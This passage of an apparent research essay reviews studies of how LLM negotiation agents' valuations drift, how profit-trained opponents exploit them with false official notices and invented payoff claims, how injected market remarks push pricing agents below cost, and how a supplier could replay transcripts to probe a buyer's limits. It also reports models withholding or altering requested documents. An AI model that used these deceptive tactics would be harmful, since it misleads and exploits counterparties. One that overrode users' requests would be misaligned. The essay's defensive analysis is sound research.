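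Strotz had already described two remedies. One is *precommitment*, which removes the later choice or attaches a penalty to it. For example, he took his own academic salary over twelve months instead of nine and gave up the interest. The other is *consistent planning*, picking the best plan among those you will actually follow, much as a wise chooser does. People who don't notice that their preferences will change can use neither remedy, and Strotz calls them spendthrifts.

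### An agent that cannot foresee its drift

A fresh copy of the purchasing agent would have to predict what it will accept after forty messages it hasn't read. If it can't, it is in the same position as the spendthrift. Yariv and Laibson also found this position dangerous, because once trading has costs, Dutch books are plausible only against agents with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour.

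| Reply | Does the agent have to predict its drift? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Backward reasoning or consistent planning | Yes | Trust in its later choices |
| Wise choice | Yes | A plan it will really follow |
| Resolute choice | No | The plan must still govern its choices late in the session |
| Precommitment by the developer | No | A limit that the agent can't change |
| A record of past trades | No | Access to the record in every session |
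| A margin on every trade | No | A margin of at least half the shift |

Resolute choice is a weak defence here, even though it requires no prediction. The agent can easily adopt the plan "never sell below $10", but drift changes the valuations that are supposed to keep it to the plan. The plan is also only text in the context, so compaction can delete it.

Precommitment is stronger because someone other than the agent can anticipate the problem. A developer who knows that long sessions lower the agent's price can have the software block any sale below $10. Strotz thought uncertainty about the future keeps people from binding themselves more often, and the same problem arises here. If the item turns out to be damaged and worth only $6, the block prevents a sale that the agent should make. The developer could instead let a fresh copy of the agent approve changes to the limit after reading a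 short, neutral statement of the facts. The limit would then change in response to new information but not charm, although a false statement would fool the fresh copy too.

A record of past trades directly addresses resets. If the agent follows a rule against buying back an item for more than it recently sold it for, it can still lose $3 on the first sale, but it can't complete the cycle. The rule will sometimes block a good purchase, because market prices do rise.

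The margin works even when the agent has no memory. Suppose the agent sells only for at least $1.50 more than its current valuation and buys only for at least $1.50 less. It then sells for no less than $8.50 when it values the item at $7, and buys for no more than $8.50 when it values the item at $10. The trader gains nothing and loses whatever it spent on steering the valuation. But the agent also turns down every honest deal that would gain it less than $1.50, so the developer needs to know how far the valuation moves before choosing a margin.

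## Concessions in bargaining and opponents trained for profit

Buyers raise their offers in almost every negotiation, so a rising offer is not by itself a sign of drift. Suppose the purchasing agent's employer lets it pay up to $100 for the part, but another supplier has quoted $92. The agent has no reason to pay this supplier more than $92, so that is its reservation price. If it offers $80, then $85, then $90, it is conceding, but it may still be unwilling to pay $93. If it accepts $97 after a long chat, and a fresh copy with the same facts would refuse, the most it is willing to pay has drifted, even though it kept to its employer's limit. If it pays $120, it has broken that limit. Drift can cause this, but so can a compaction that deleted the limit or a false claim that the agent believed.

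Researchers can read offers and breaches from a transcript, but to find the reservation price they need to run the tests on copies described earlier. Most of the negotiation studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded only offers and deals.

A standard formula describes how a buyer can concede while its reservation price $r$ stays fixed:

$$p(t) = p_0 + (r - p_0)\,t^{1/e}$$

Here $p_0$ is the opening offer and $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the negotiation. With an opening offer of $80 and a reservation price of $92, a buyer with $e = 0.5$ offers $83 at the halfway point and a buyer with $e = 2$ offers about $88. The second buyer seems much more willing to concede, but neither would pay more than $92.

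### Concession curves

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fitted a more flexible curve to the offers of people and of four small OpenAI models:

$$y(x) = d + b\tanh(ax - c)$$

The offer at turn $x$ is $y$. The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe a negotiator who holds firm, gives way quickly and then holds firm again. Its centre is $d$, the offers can move by $2b$ in total, $a$ sets how abruptly they move, and $c$ sets when. The two bends of the S are $1.32/|a|$ turns apart, which gives a rigidity index for a negotiation of $T$ turns:

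$$\text{CRI} = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

An index near 1 means the negotiator made its concessions in a short burst, and an index near 0 means it made them throughout the negotiation.

The buyer and seller bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller could accept no less than $225,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the human data came from an earlier study of the same task. The table gives the results for negotiations in ordinary language.

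| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

People split the difference, but two of the models usually settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. That was the seller's reservation price from the start, so these settlements don't show that it fell. Several of the models, when playing the seller, often revealed it early, against their instructions, and a buyer who knows the lowest acceptable price has little reason to offer more.

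Bargaining power also had little effect on the models. Shah and colleagues wrote prompts that made one side strong or weak, for example by giving it other options or a reason to hurry. GPT-4.1 nano's median settlement was $235,000 whether the prompt made the buyer strong, the buyer weak, the seller strong or the seller weak.

The prompts may explain some of this. The printed prompts for strong and weak buyers both give $225,000 as the buyer's target price, and most of the model buyers opened at that price. The fitted curves are also weak evidence, because a formula with four adjustable parameters can match five or six offers almost regardless of what the negotiator does.

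### Opening anchors

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in the same 600 cases. The seller always named the first price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds. In 400 of the cases the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both.

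As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its minimum price on average, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It captured 77.0% of the available gain and still closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides. It also conceded faster than any other seller. The researchers measured this with the share of its remaining margin that a seller gives up each round,

$$c_t = \frac{p_t - p_{t+1}}{p_t - s}$$

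where $p_t$ is its current price and $s$ its minimum. The average for o3 was 0.55. At that rate, a seller with a minimum of $100 that opens at $304 would drop to $192 and then to $141. If it had opened at $200, it would have dropped to $145 and then to $120. The first seller has cut its price by $163 in two rounds, and it would still refuse $99.

o3 differed from the other models in many ways, so its results don't establish that a high opening price wins negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about twice its minimum and still captured 72.6% of the gain as a seller. It conceded more slowly, at 0.43 a round, and closed fewer deals. To isolate the effect of the opening, researchers would have to make the same model open at randomly chosen prices.

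Conceding quickly didn't even help buyers close deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest concession rate of any buyer, 0.67. It captured 24.3% of the gain and reached agreement in 86.4% of cases, both the lowest of any buyer.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that opening prices matter. Its agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers drew each agent's priorities at random, so if the agents had bargained well, their deals would have varied with those priorities. The agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than they followed the priorities. Knowing what the other side wanted didn't help the agents. When only the seller knew, it did worse than when neither side did, and the buyer did better, because the seller tended to use the information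 to accommodate the buyer.

However, each agent's walk-away point was the worst deal the rules allowed, so almost any agreement was better than none. An opening price could have less influence on an agent with a firm limit or a rival quote. If the opening price is so high that the agent refuses it outright, the refusal can shift later answers in either direction, as in Jordan's experiments.

### Breaking the limit

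In the other 200 cases of the tournament, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal broke at least one side's limit. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their averages across all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly a fifth of those figures, so neither model broke its limit against the other four. Testing them against only those four buyers would have missed the problem.

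Where a deal could benefit both sides, each model broke its limit in less than 1% of cases. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found more frequent breaches. Nine models bargained over 50 consumer products for up to 30 rounds, with five budget levels ranging from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, o3 in 2.7% and GPT-4.1 in 2.2%. All the breaches occurred when the budget was below the retail price.

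Since o3 and GPT-4.1 took part in both studies, the difference probably comes from the set-up. In the tournament, agents made formal offers through software and were prompted to check each offer against their limit. Zhu and colleagues let the agents bargain in free text and had GPT-4o decide from the conversation whether they had reached a deal and at what price. If GPT-4o misread a conversation, it could record a breach that hadn't happened, which matters when the rates are only 2% or 3%.

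An agent can also waste money without breaking its limit. Buyers in this study bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budgets. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail because they could afford it. Counting breaches is therefore a poor way to check whether an agent is bargaining well. This behavior isn't drift, though, because the budget was in the prompt from the beginning.

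### An opponent trained only on profit

The opponents so far were ordinary models with instructions to bargain well. A determined supplier could instead search for whatever makes one particular buyer pay the most. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built an opponent of this kind. (A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) If $\phi$ is the opponent's strategy and $\pi$ the fixed behaviour of the target model, the search looks for

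$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,s_{\text{opp}}(\phi, \pi)\,]$$

where $s_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's profit, or surplus, from one game.

The opponent was always GPT-5.2, and its prompt set its strategy. The initial prompt described the game and told it to maximise its own payoff. In each of five rounds, the search program wrote three variants of each prompt in its pool, played every variant against the target several times, and kept the four with the highest average profit. Profit was the only feedback; the program had no list of known attacks, and no judge model read the conversations.

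They then played 20 new games with the winning prompt and compared them with 20 games using the initial prompt. Testing on new games matters because a search that keeps the best of many variants will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

The study used six target models and four games. Each game had at most ten turns in total between the two players. The ranges below give the lowest and highest averages among the target models.

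| Game | Opponent's surplus before the search | Opponent's surplus after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Divide 100 units, with a cost of 30 to each player | 20.3 to 22.0 | 39.1 to 65.0 |
| Bid in secret for an item worth 30 to each player | 4.5 to 14.5 | 16.8 to 29.2 |
| Trade a service that costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer | 17.9 to 29.1 | 36.8 to 60.3 |
| Share the 100-unit cost of a project worth 70 to each player | 14.5 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 70.0 |

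The opponent's surplus rose against every target in every game. How bad this was for the target is easiest to see in the bargaining game. If the opponent takes $u$ units, the target gets $100 - u$, and each player subtracts its cost of 30:

$$s_{\text{opp}} = u - 30, \qquad s_{\text{target}} = 70 - u, \qquad s_{\text{opp}} + s_{\text{target}} = 40$$

An equal split gives each player 20, about what the opponent earned before the search. If the opponent earns more than 40 from a deal, the target must earn less than the zero it would get by refusing, so no belief about the opponent's costs or patience can justify accepting. GPT-OSS-120B still accepted 5 units for 30 in all 20 games, which gave the opponent a surplus of 65.

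GPT-5.2 refused deals more often than the other targets, but when it gave in it lost more than three of them did. It appears to have resisted best because the opponent averaged only 39.1 against it, but that average includes games without a deal, in which both players got zero. GPT-5.2's own average was −13.1, so the two averages add up to 26, while those for every other target add up to 40. A sum of 26 would result if GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and refused in the other seven. In those 13 games, the opponent would have earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20.

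Some of the winning opponents' tactics were ordinary bargaining, such as extreme opening offers, false urgency, invented spending caps and repeated questions about the target's lowest price. In others, the opponent lied about the game itself, such as how it calculated payoffs, or posed as an official who could order the target to accept. Four of the six types of tactic that Wang and colleagues list for the bargaining game include false official notices, false technical claims or commands, although they write that the opponent didn't mainly rely on the fake instructions familiar from computer security. They don't report how much money each type made.

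Pursuing profit doesn't always lead to deception. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sell using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to increase a reward, here its total profit. The seller had several products, several buyers and a limited number of messages. It learned to offer each product to a buyer who valued it highly, which creates value as well as capturing it, and it matched or beat much larger models at capturing surplus. Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models to sell and buy, and found that reinforcement learning could make a bargainer more willing to concede. Imitating a stronger model roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then increased the number of deals again but reduced their share.

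### Rules drawn from the losses

Wang and colleagues then tried to protect the targets. They picked the games in which a target had lost the most and gave the transcripts to the same model, which summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules. They added this list to the start of the target's prompt and changed nothing else. The table shows the average results in the bargaining game.

| Target | Opponent's surplus after the search | Target's surplus without rules | Target's surplus with rules |
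|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM 4.6 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi K2 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

All six targets went from losing money to making some. The average surplus also became positive in the trading and project games, and in the auction the opponent no longer won the item for almost nothing.

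This result is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but the test was easy. The rules came from games against one opponent, and the targets then faced that same opponent, which could not change its prompt in response. A real supplier would search for a new prompt. Wang and colleagues mention early evidence that most protected targets withstand a new search, while a minority need further rounds of training, but they give no figures.

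The rules may also make the targets too quick to refuse offers. With the rules, the targets earned between 1.55 and 9.30, well below the 20 they would get from an equal split. Some shortfall is natural because the opponent was still making aggressive offers. But a target could reach these averages either by bargaining its way to a modest profit or by refusing most offers and occasionally taking an equal split. Nobody tested the protected targets against an honest opponent, where a habit of refusing would lose them good deals.

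### What the opponent exploited

These results don't establish that the targets' valuations drifted. A model that believes a false claim about how the game calculates payoffs can accept 5 units while still trying to maximise its own surplus. It would have been deceived, as with the rival supplier's invented fault, without its valuations changing. The two players had at most ten turns between them, which left little time for a history to build up, and a single message may have been enough to win the concession.

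The study doesn't rule out drift either. Repeated questions and small, matched concessions take several turns to work, and a target that has refused twice may respond differently to a third demand. The study has no control that would separate these effects.

To add the missing control, researchers could present the final offer that each target accepted to a fresh copy of the model and to other copies given different amounts of the preceding text. The percentages below are invented.

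| What the copy reads before an offer of 5 units | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| The rules of the game | 1% |
| The rules and a neutral list of the opponent's claims | 60% |
| The rules and the opponent's last message, word for word | 85% |
| The rules and the whole negotiation | 95% |

In this example, the content of the false claims accounts for 59 percentage points, and drift accounts for the other 35. The wording of one message causes 25 points of that drift, and only 10 depend on the rest of the negotiation, so shortening the session would help the target very little.

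Wang and colleagues recorded full transcripts, so they could run this control without new games. The control would also show whether the losses meet the previous section's conditions for repeatable gains, because a lie that works on a fresh copy can work again in every session.

### Emotional buyers and gloomy market reports

Researchers have searched for profitable emotions as well. In Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, a buyer's strategy is a table of probabilities for moving between seven emotions, such as from anger to sadness. Before each message, the software draws the next emotion and tells the buyer that it feels this way. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates the most successful strategies over many generations. The reward for a negotiation is zero if there is no deal, and otherwise

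$$R = \alpha\,\frac{b}{1 + \log e}$$

where $b$ is the buyer's saving on a scale from 0 to 1, $e$ is the number of rounds and $\alpha$ is a constant. The formula puts a high value on speed. With natural logarithms, a 20% saving after two rounds scores $0.118\alpha$, while a 30% saving after ten rounds scores only $0.091\alpha$.

Long and colleagues tested the evolved buyers in 20 scenarios based on Craigslist advertisements, with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in all nine pairings. The evolved buyers saved more and reached deals more often and faster than buyers with no assigned emotion or a single fixed one. But an instruction to feel angry can change what a buyer offers as well as how it writes, so the sellers may have been responding to lower offers, as in ordinary bargaining. A test of whether emotion itself affected the sellers would have to keep the sequence of offers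 the same and change only the wording.

Words can also reach an agent through its market data. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which two or three competing firms let language models set their prices for 300 rounds. They changed how one firm's agent received its information, without changing the market or telling the agent what to do. Some changes affected only the format or order of the figures. The most powerful was a short remark about the state of the market, such as a report of weak demand. The researchers measured the outcome with

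$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds, $\pi^N$ is their profit in competitive equilibrium and $\pi^M$ is their profit if they set prices together as a monopoly would. A score of 0 therefore means normal competition and 1 means perfect collusion.

In a two-firm market with Gemma 2 9B, one gloomy remark lowered the score from −0.15 to −3.84. Given this simulation's costs and demand, firms lose money on average when the score is below about −1.9, so the remark helped turn a profitable market into one where firms sold below cost. Larger models were not reliably safer. The same remark moved the score by 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.39 for the 14B version, 0.35 for the 72B version and 1.88 for Llama 3.1 70B. Neutral remarks in the same place mostly had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the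 result.

This comes closer to a shift in valuation than the lies in the bargaining games do, because the agents' instructions already specified demand and the remark contained no figures. Still, an agent might reasonably treat a report of weak demand as new information. It also read the remark again in every round, so the 300 rounds don't show that the effect accumulated. Removing the remark halfway through would test this. If prices recovered at once, the agent was responding to the current text, but if they stayed low, its record of recent low prices was probably the reason.

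Deleting the commentary before the agent saw it removed the effect completely, although in a real market this would sometimes discard useful news. A second defence helped only partly. The agent was instructed to keep its price above cost and close to its previous price, and software corrected any price that broke these rules.

### Equilibrium play and agents that hold firm

Another way to look for weakness is to compare a model with *equilibrium* play, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026) does this for auctions, markets and public goods games. It reports that the models concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring and pressure. This is evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show that the models' valuations drift over an interaction.

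Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine models with equilibrium play in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, where only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in equilibrium. When delay was costly, the extra rounds used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and created more value, so slow bargaining wasn't a sign of giving in. The split depended most on the patience stated in each side's prompt, which the developer sets before the session starts. Stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment produced.

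The same study has some of the best evidence that agents can hold firm. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest in none.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, reached a similar result with 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models negotiated against a simulation that set its prices by a fixed formula and used a language model only to write its messages. Each model played 600 games in which no deal could benefit both sides. Twelve never agreed to a deal in these games, and Qwen 3.6 Plus agreed to one. A few models made offers beyond their own limit in some of these games, but the simulation happened not to accept them.

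The models' bargaining styles were also stable. A model that opened high and held its price did so against all six types of counterpart. In a longer test, the researchers chained trades together and carried over the agent's cash and its beliefs about suppliers. Five of seven models turned $100 into between $380 and $443 and never went bankrupt. The agent carried forward a summary of its past rather than the whole conversation, so this isn't quite a test of a long history.

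Within their limits, though, the models were swayed by the counterpart's tone. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts whose messages revealed their attitude with counterparts that used the same kind of pricing formula but wrote neutrally. All 13 models captured less of the gain when the messages revealed attitude, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points. Friendly messages led them to concede too much. When the researchers retested 11 of the models with real products and a public reference price, the loss was smaller for all of them. The added information may have made them rely less on tone.

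A model that does well against ordinary opponents may still do badly against a trained one. The stronger models in Liang and Xu's experiment, including GPT-5.2, accepted losing contracts in at most 0.6% of negotiations. But GPT-5.2 appears to have accepted a loss in 13 of 20 games against an opponent that had searched for its weaknesses. The two studies used different games, and neither tested any of the best models available in late 2026, but the gap is very large.

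Liang and Xu recommend that software check the profit of every contract that a weaker model accepts. In the bargaining game, a program that blocked any share below 30 units would have prevented all of the losing deals, regardless of how the target valued them. For the purchasing agent, the same kind of check would stop a payment of $120 but allow one of $97, so it would miss any drift between the $92 worth paying for the part and the employer's $100 limit.

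## Whether tests on fresh copies predict behaviour late in a session

If a supplier knows which model the buyer's purchasing agent uses, it can put hundreds of questions to fresh copies before the negotiation starts. It might ask whether they would pay $95 for the part or accept slower delivery for $3 less. The answers show the model's valuations when it is asked a single question in a new session, and the supplier could use them to plan its offers.

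One argument that such a map is useless against an agent deep in a session depends on the four claims below.

| Claim | What follows if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| The map describes how the model chooses with no history | The map misleads the supplier from the first message, so history isn't the reason it fails |
| The live agent chooses with a history | The map applies directly |
| History changes choices enough to reverse trades that look profitable on the map | The map still works if the supplier leaves a safety margin |
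| The supplier can't correct for the change | The map is wrong, but the supplier can exploit the agent without it |

The claim that the live agent has a history is nearly always true. The main exceptions are the opening messages and agents whose software starts each decision afresh. The other three claims are less certain.

### Maps that fail with no history

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that one-shot tests predict other one-shot choices well. They are less reliable when the format changes, even if there is no conversation history.

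*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences both from direct questions and from their choices in strategic games. The models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in the direct questions than in the games. A supplier who relied on the direct questions would therefore overestimate the buyer's generosity. Expressed values may also depend on answer length, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short and long answers.

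A model may behave differently in a live negotiation than in a one-question test because the negotiation involves strategy and more text, even if the session's history has no effect. A researcher can check this by putting a fresh copy into the negotiation, with the same instructions and format, and recording its first reply.

### How much history changes choices

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, reports a very large gap between fresh copies and copies with a history. Over ten rounds of conversation, a simulated executive discussed with a model whether removing a senior employee called Alex had been right. The executive then changed course and asked for a matching letter or announcement. For example, an executive who had defended the removal throughout now wanted to offer Alex the job back. When the same requests came as the first message of a new conversation, five models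 wrote all 130 documents. (Yang could no longer access the sixth, Gemini, for this check.)

In a second scenario, a founder talked through the company's plans to go public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

| Model | Documents about Alex delivered (of 45) | Board emails that kept the founder's decision (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 0 |
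| GLM-5 | 34 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (Alex), GPT-5.4 (board) | 45 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 delivered every document about Alex, but GPT-5.4 wrote none of the board emails as asked. In 13 of 15 cases, it wrote an email announcing something like a pause or a delay instead.

Some of this may be reasonable. In 38 of its 41 failures, Claude held the document back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider, and a fresh copy that knew the executive's earlier position might have done the same. Yang's fresh copies saw only the request, so we can't tell drift from a sensible response to new information. Either way, someone relying on a one-shot map would have predicted a document every time, and for Claude would have been wrong in 91% of cases.

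Most comparisons find smaller effects. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on healthcare decisions, either in one continuous session or in separate conversations. When allocating care between two patients, the models chose at random 83% of the time in the continuous session and 64% in separate conversations. The main conclusions held in both formats, but no model shifted in the same direction on every question, so adding a fixed amount to every answer wouldn't correct for the difference between formats.

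*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared conversations in which the user's latest message was equally personal but the earlier ones varied in how personal they were. Of 832 comparisons across four models, 119 (14.3%) showed a significant difference. The most frequent difference was in how readily the models accepted the user's view of the situation, which could matter in a negotiation. The number of significant results doesn't show how large the differences were.

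Conversation history can also make an agent less competent without changing what it values. A buying agent that miscalculates a discount late in a session loses money even if its valuations are steady. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o mini completed 69% of tasks when its own earlier replies stayed in the context and 90% when they didn't. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that extra discussion that left the task unchanged lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across eight models, although GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 still scored at least 85% on code in every multi-turn condition.

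### Stable rankings and safety margins

The best evidence against large shifts comes from an appendix to *Utility Engineering* (2025). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving a model's weights from deletion. Some questions stood alone and others followed a long software bug report with its code. The rankings in the two conditions were highly correlated. The average values of seven options also changed little as the researchers revealed more of the report over ten stages.

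These models are old, and the bug report had nothing to do with the choices. A supplier's messages are about the purchase and try to influence it. A high correlation can also hide many reversals. If the values follow a normal distribution and $r$ is the correlation between the two conditions, the share of pairs that change order is

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At $r = 0.95$, this is about 10% of pairs. In most of them, the two items are close in value, so getting one wrong usually matters little. But bargaining happens near the reservation price, where close choices are common. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that a model's ranking is steadier than the strength of its preferences.

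A supplier can allow for moderate drift. Let $v_0$ be the highest price that a fresh copy accepts and $v_0 + d$ the highest price that the live agent accepts. An offer at price $p$ succeeds when

$$p \le v_0 + d$$

If $v_0$ is $92 and $d$ never exceeds $5 in either direction, the agent will accept $87 in every session. A supplier whose costs are $80 can charge that price and earn $7 per part without knowing how the conversation has affected the agent's limit. It gives up at most $10 per part, which happens when the limit has risen to $97. The map therefore becomes useless only if drift exceeds the supplier's profit margin, which is a stronger condition than drift being detectable.

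The persona changes that Ding and colleagues measured appeared early and then declined slightly. If valuations behave the same way, a supplier could measure copies after a few messages and use the results for the rest of the session. No study has shown that valuations follow this pattern. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that a model's priorities reverse abruptly once a situation passes some threshold. It studies this with 3,302 moral dilemmas that become harder over five steps. But each step also changes the facts, so a reversal could be a response to the new situation.

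### Replaying the conversation into copies

A supplier with access to the same model may not need the one-shot map. The live agent's memory of the conversation is text, and the supplier has a transcript of everything the two sides wrote to each other. It can paste this transcript into its own copy of the model, with the buyer's messages marked as the model's own, add a possible next offer and see how the copy responds. This is the snapshot-then-probe method used by an opponent. The supplier can test each price hundreds of times before it sends anything to the real buyer.

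The figures below are invented. The supplier's costs are $80 per part, and a refusal means no sale.

| Offer | Fresh copy accepts | Expected profit, using fresh copies | Copy with the transcript accepts | Expected profit, using the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 90% | $9.00 | 98% | $9.80 |
| $95 | 20% | $3.00 | 85% | $12.75 |
| $100 | 3% | $0.60 | 50% | $10.00 |

The supplier's best asking price is $90 according to the one-shot map and $95 according to the replay. If the replay is accurate, asking for $95 instead of $90 is worth another $2.95 per part to the supplier.

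Several things can make it inaccurate, the most important probably being the buyer's private instructions. The supplier doesn't know the $100 limit or the rival's quote of $92, and a copy without them is bargaining for a different employer. It can guess, though. If $g$ is a guess at the instructions, $r_t$ the buyer's reply at turn $t$ and $h_t$ the conversation before it, then Bayes' rule gives

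$$P(g \mid r_1, \dots, r_n) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid g, h_t)$$

If each of ten replies is 1.5 times as likely under a limit of $100 as under a limit of $110, all ten together are about 58 times as likely under the $100 limit. The supplier can compute these probabilities directly if the model is open-weight, but with most closed models it would have to compare sample replies instead.

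The calculation is less reliable when the agent reasons in private, because its replies depend on text that the supplier can't see. Negotiation software often removes the agent's reasoning before passing its message to the supplier. The supplier also can't see tool results, such as other suppliers' quotes, or notes from earlier sessions, which can strongly influence the agent's decisions.

The visible transcript may also differ from what the model reads. The agent software in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) rebuilt what the model was shown of the conversation at every step and shortened old tool results as the context filled up. Salle and colleagues tested software that replaced old results with a placeholder. A supplier wouldn't know when the buyer's software had shortened or replaced old results, or whether it had compacted the conversation.

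Model updates are easier to deal with, because the supplier can repeat its tests if it notices the change and has access to the new version. Random variation limits how well the supplier can predict a single reply, but it can still choose the offer with the highest average profit, which is mostly what a supplier with many customers would care about.

Knowing the buyer well helps only if it leads to a good offer, and the agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested didn't reliably turn such knowledge into good offers. A supplier could avoid this weakness by having an ordinary program set the price from the replay results.

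### Mapping every history or finding one that pays

A complete map of the agent with its history would have to cover every conversation it might have. If the supplier has only five possible replies at each of ten turns, the number of histories is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

At 100 answers per history, the map would take almost a billion answers. It would also cover only the supplier's side of the conversation, since the buyer can reply to the same message in different ways.

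An opponent can exploit an agent without mapping its valuations, because the opponent needs only one profitable course of play that works repeatedly on that agent. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues tried at most 60 prompt variants per target, and the winning prompt still made large profits in new games.

This result covers a narrow set of conditions. The new games had the same rules and payoffs as the ones used in the search, and each opponent played only the model it had trained against. The paper and its appendices also contain no test on an ordinary rewording of the target's instructions. The defensive rules described earlier did change the targets' prompts, but they came from the attacks, so they don't show how a strategy would fare against a buyer whose prompt differed in ordinary ways.

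Bargaining skill does seem to transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model against a single seller model. Its reward for a deal was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the agreed price. With a budget of $100 and a cost of $60, a price of $70 earns 0.75. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlocks, and then learned to persuade. It remained effective against stronger sellers that it hadn't met in training and against sellers with hostile personas.

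But the software never let the training seller accept a price below its cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to trick that particular model into a losing deal. This may be why the buyer's methods transferred. A false notice about how one game calculates payoffs could be much more specific to its target.

### Testing at several depths

The agent's owner can also replay conversations, and it has the instructions, hidden reasoning, tool results and memories that the supplier lacks. The owner should save the exact input that the software sends to the model, because the visible conversation may be incomplete.

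The owner could copy 20 real sessions at five depths, for example after 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 messages, and ask each copy for 100 answers at each of six prices. That takes 60,000 short answers, which is manageable for a company that makes large purchases this way. If the acceptance rates at 40 messages match those at zero, the one-shot test was good enough for this kind of session. The owner should also test just before and just after a compaction.

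Ordinary sessions won't reveal what a determined opponent could do, so some test conversations should come from an opponent that looks for ways to profit. The tests also need repeating for each model and each kind of task, because a single scenario can be misleading. In Yang's results, DeepSeek V4-Pro delivered 44 of 45 documents about Alex but only one of 15 board emails that kept the founder's decision.

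### Approval by a fresh copy

The software could also have a fresh copy approve each deal based on a neutral statement of the facts, as suggested earlier for changes to a price limit.

Research on error checking gives some reason to expect fresh copies to help as reviewers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. However, the evidence on fresh copies is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. Scores combine the share of errors the model found with the share of its reports that were correct.

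| Reviewer | Score (%) | Errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the work | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| Same session, one review | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 23.8 | 21.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 | 22.7 |

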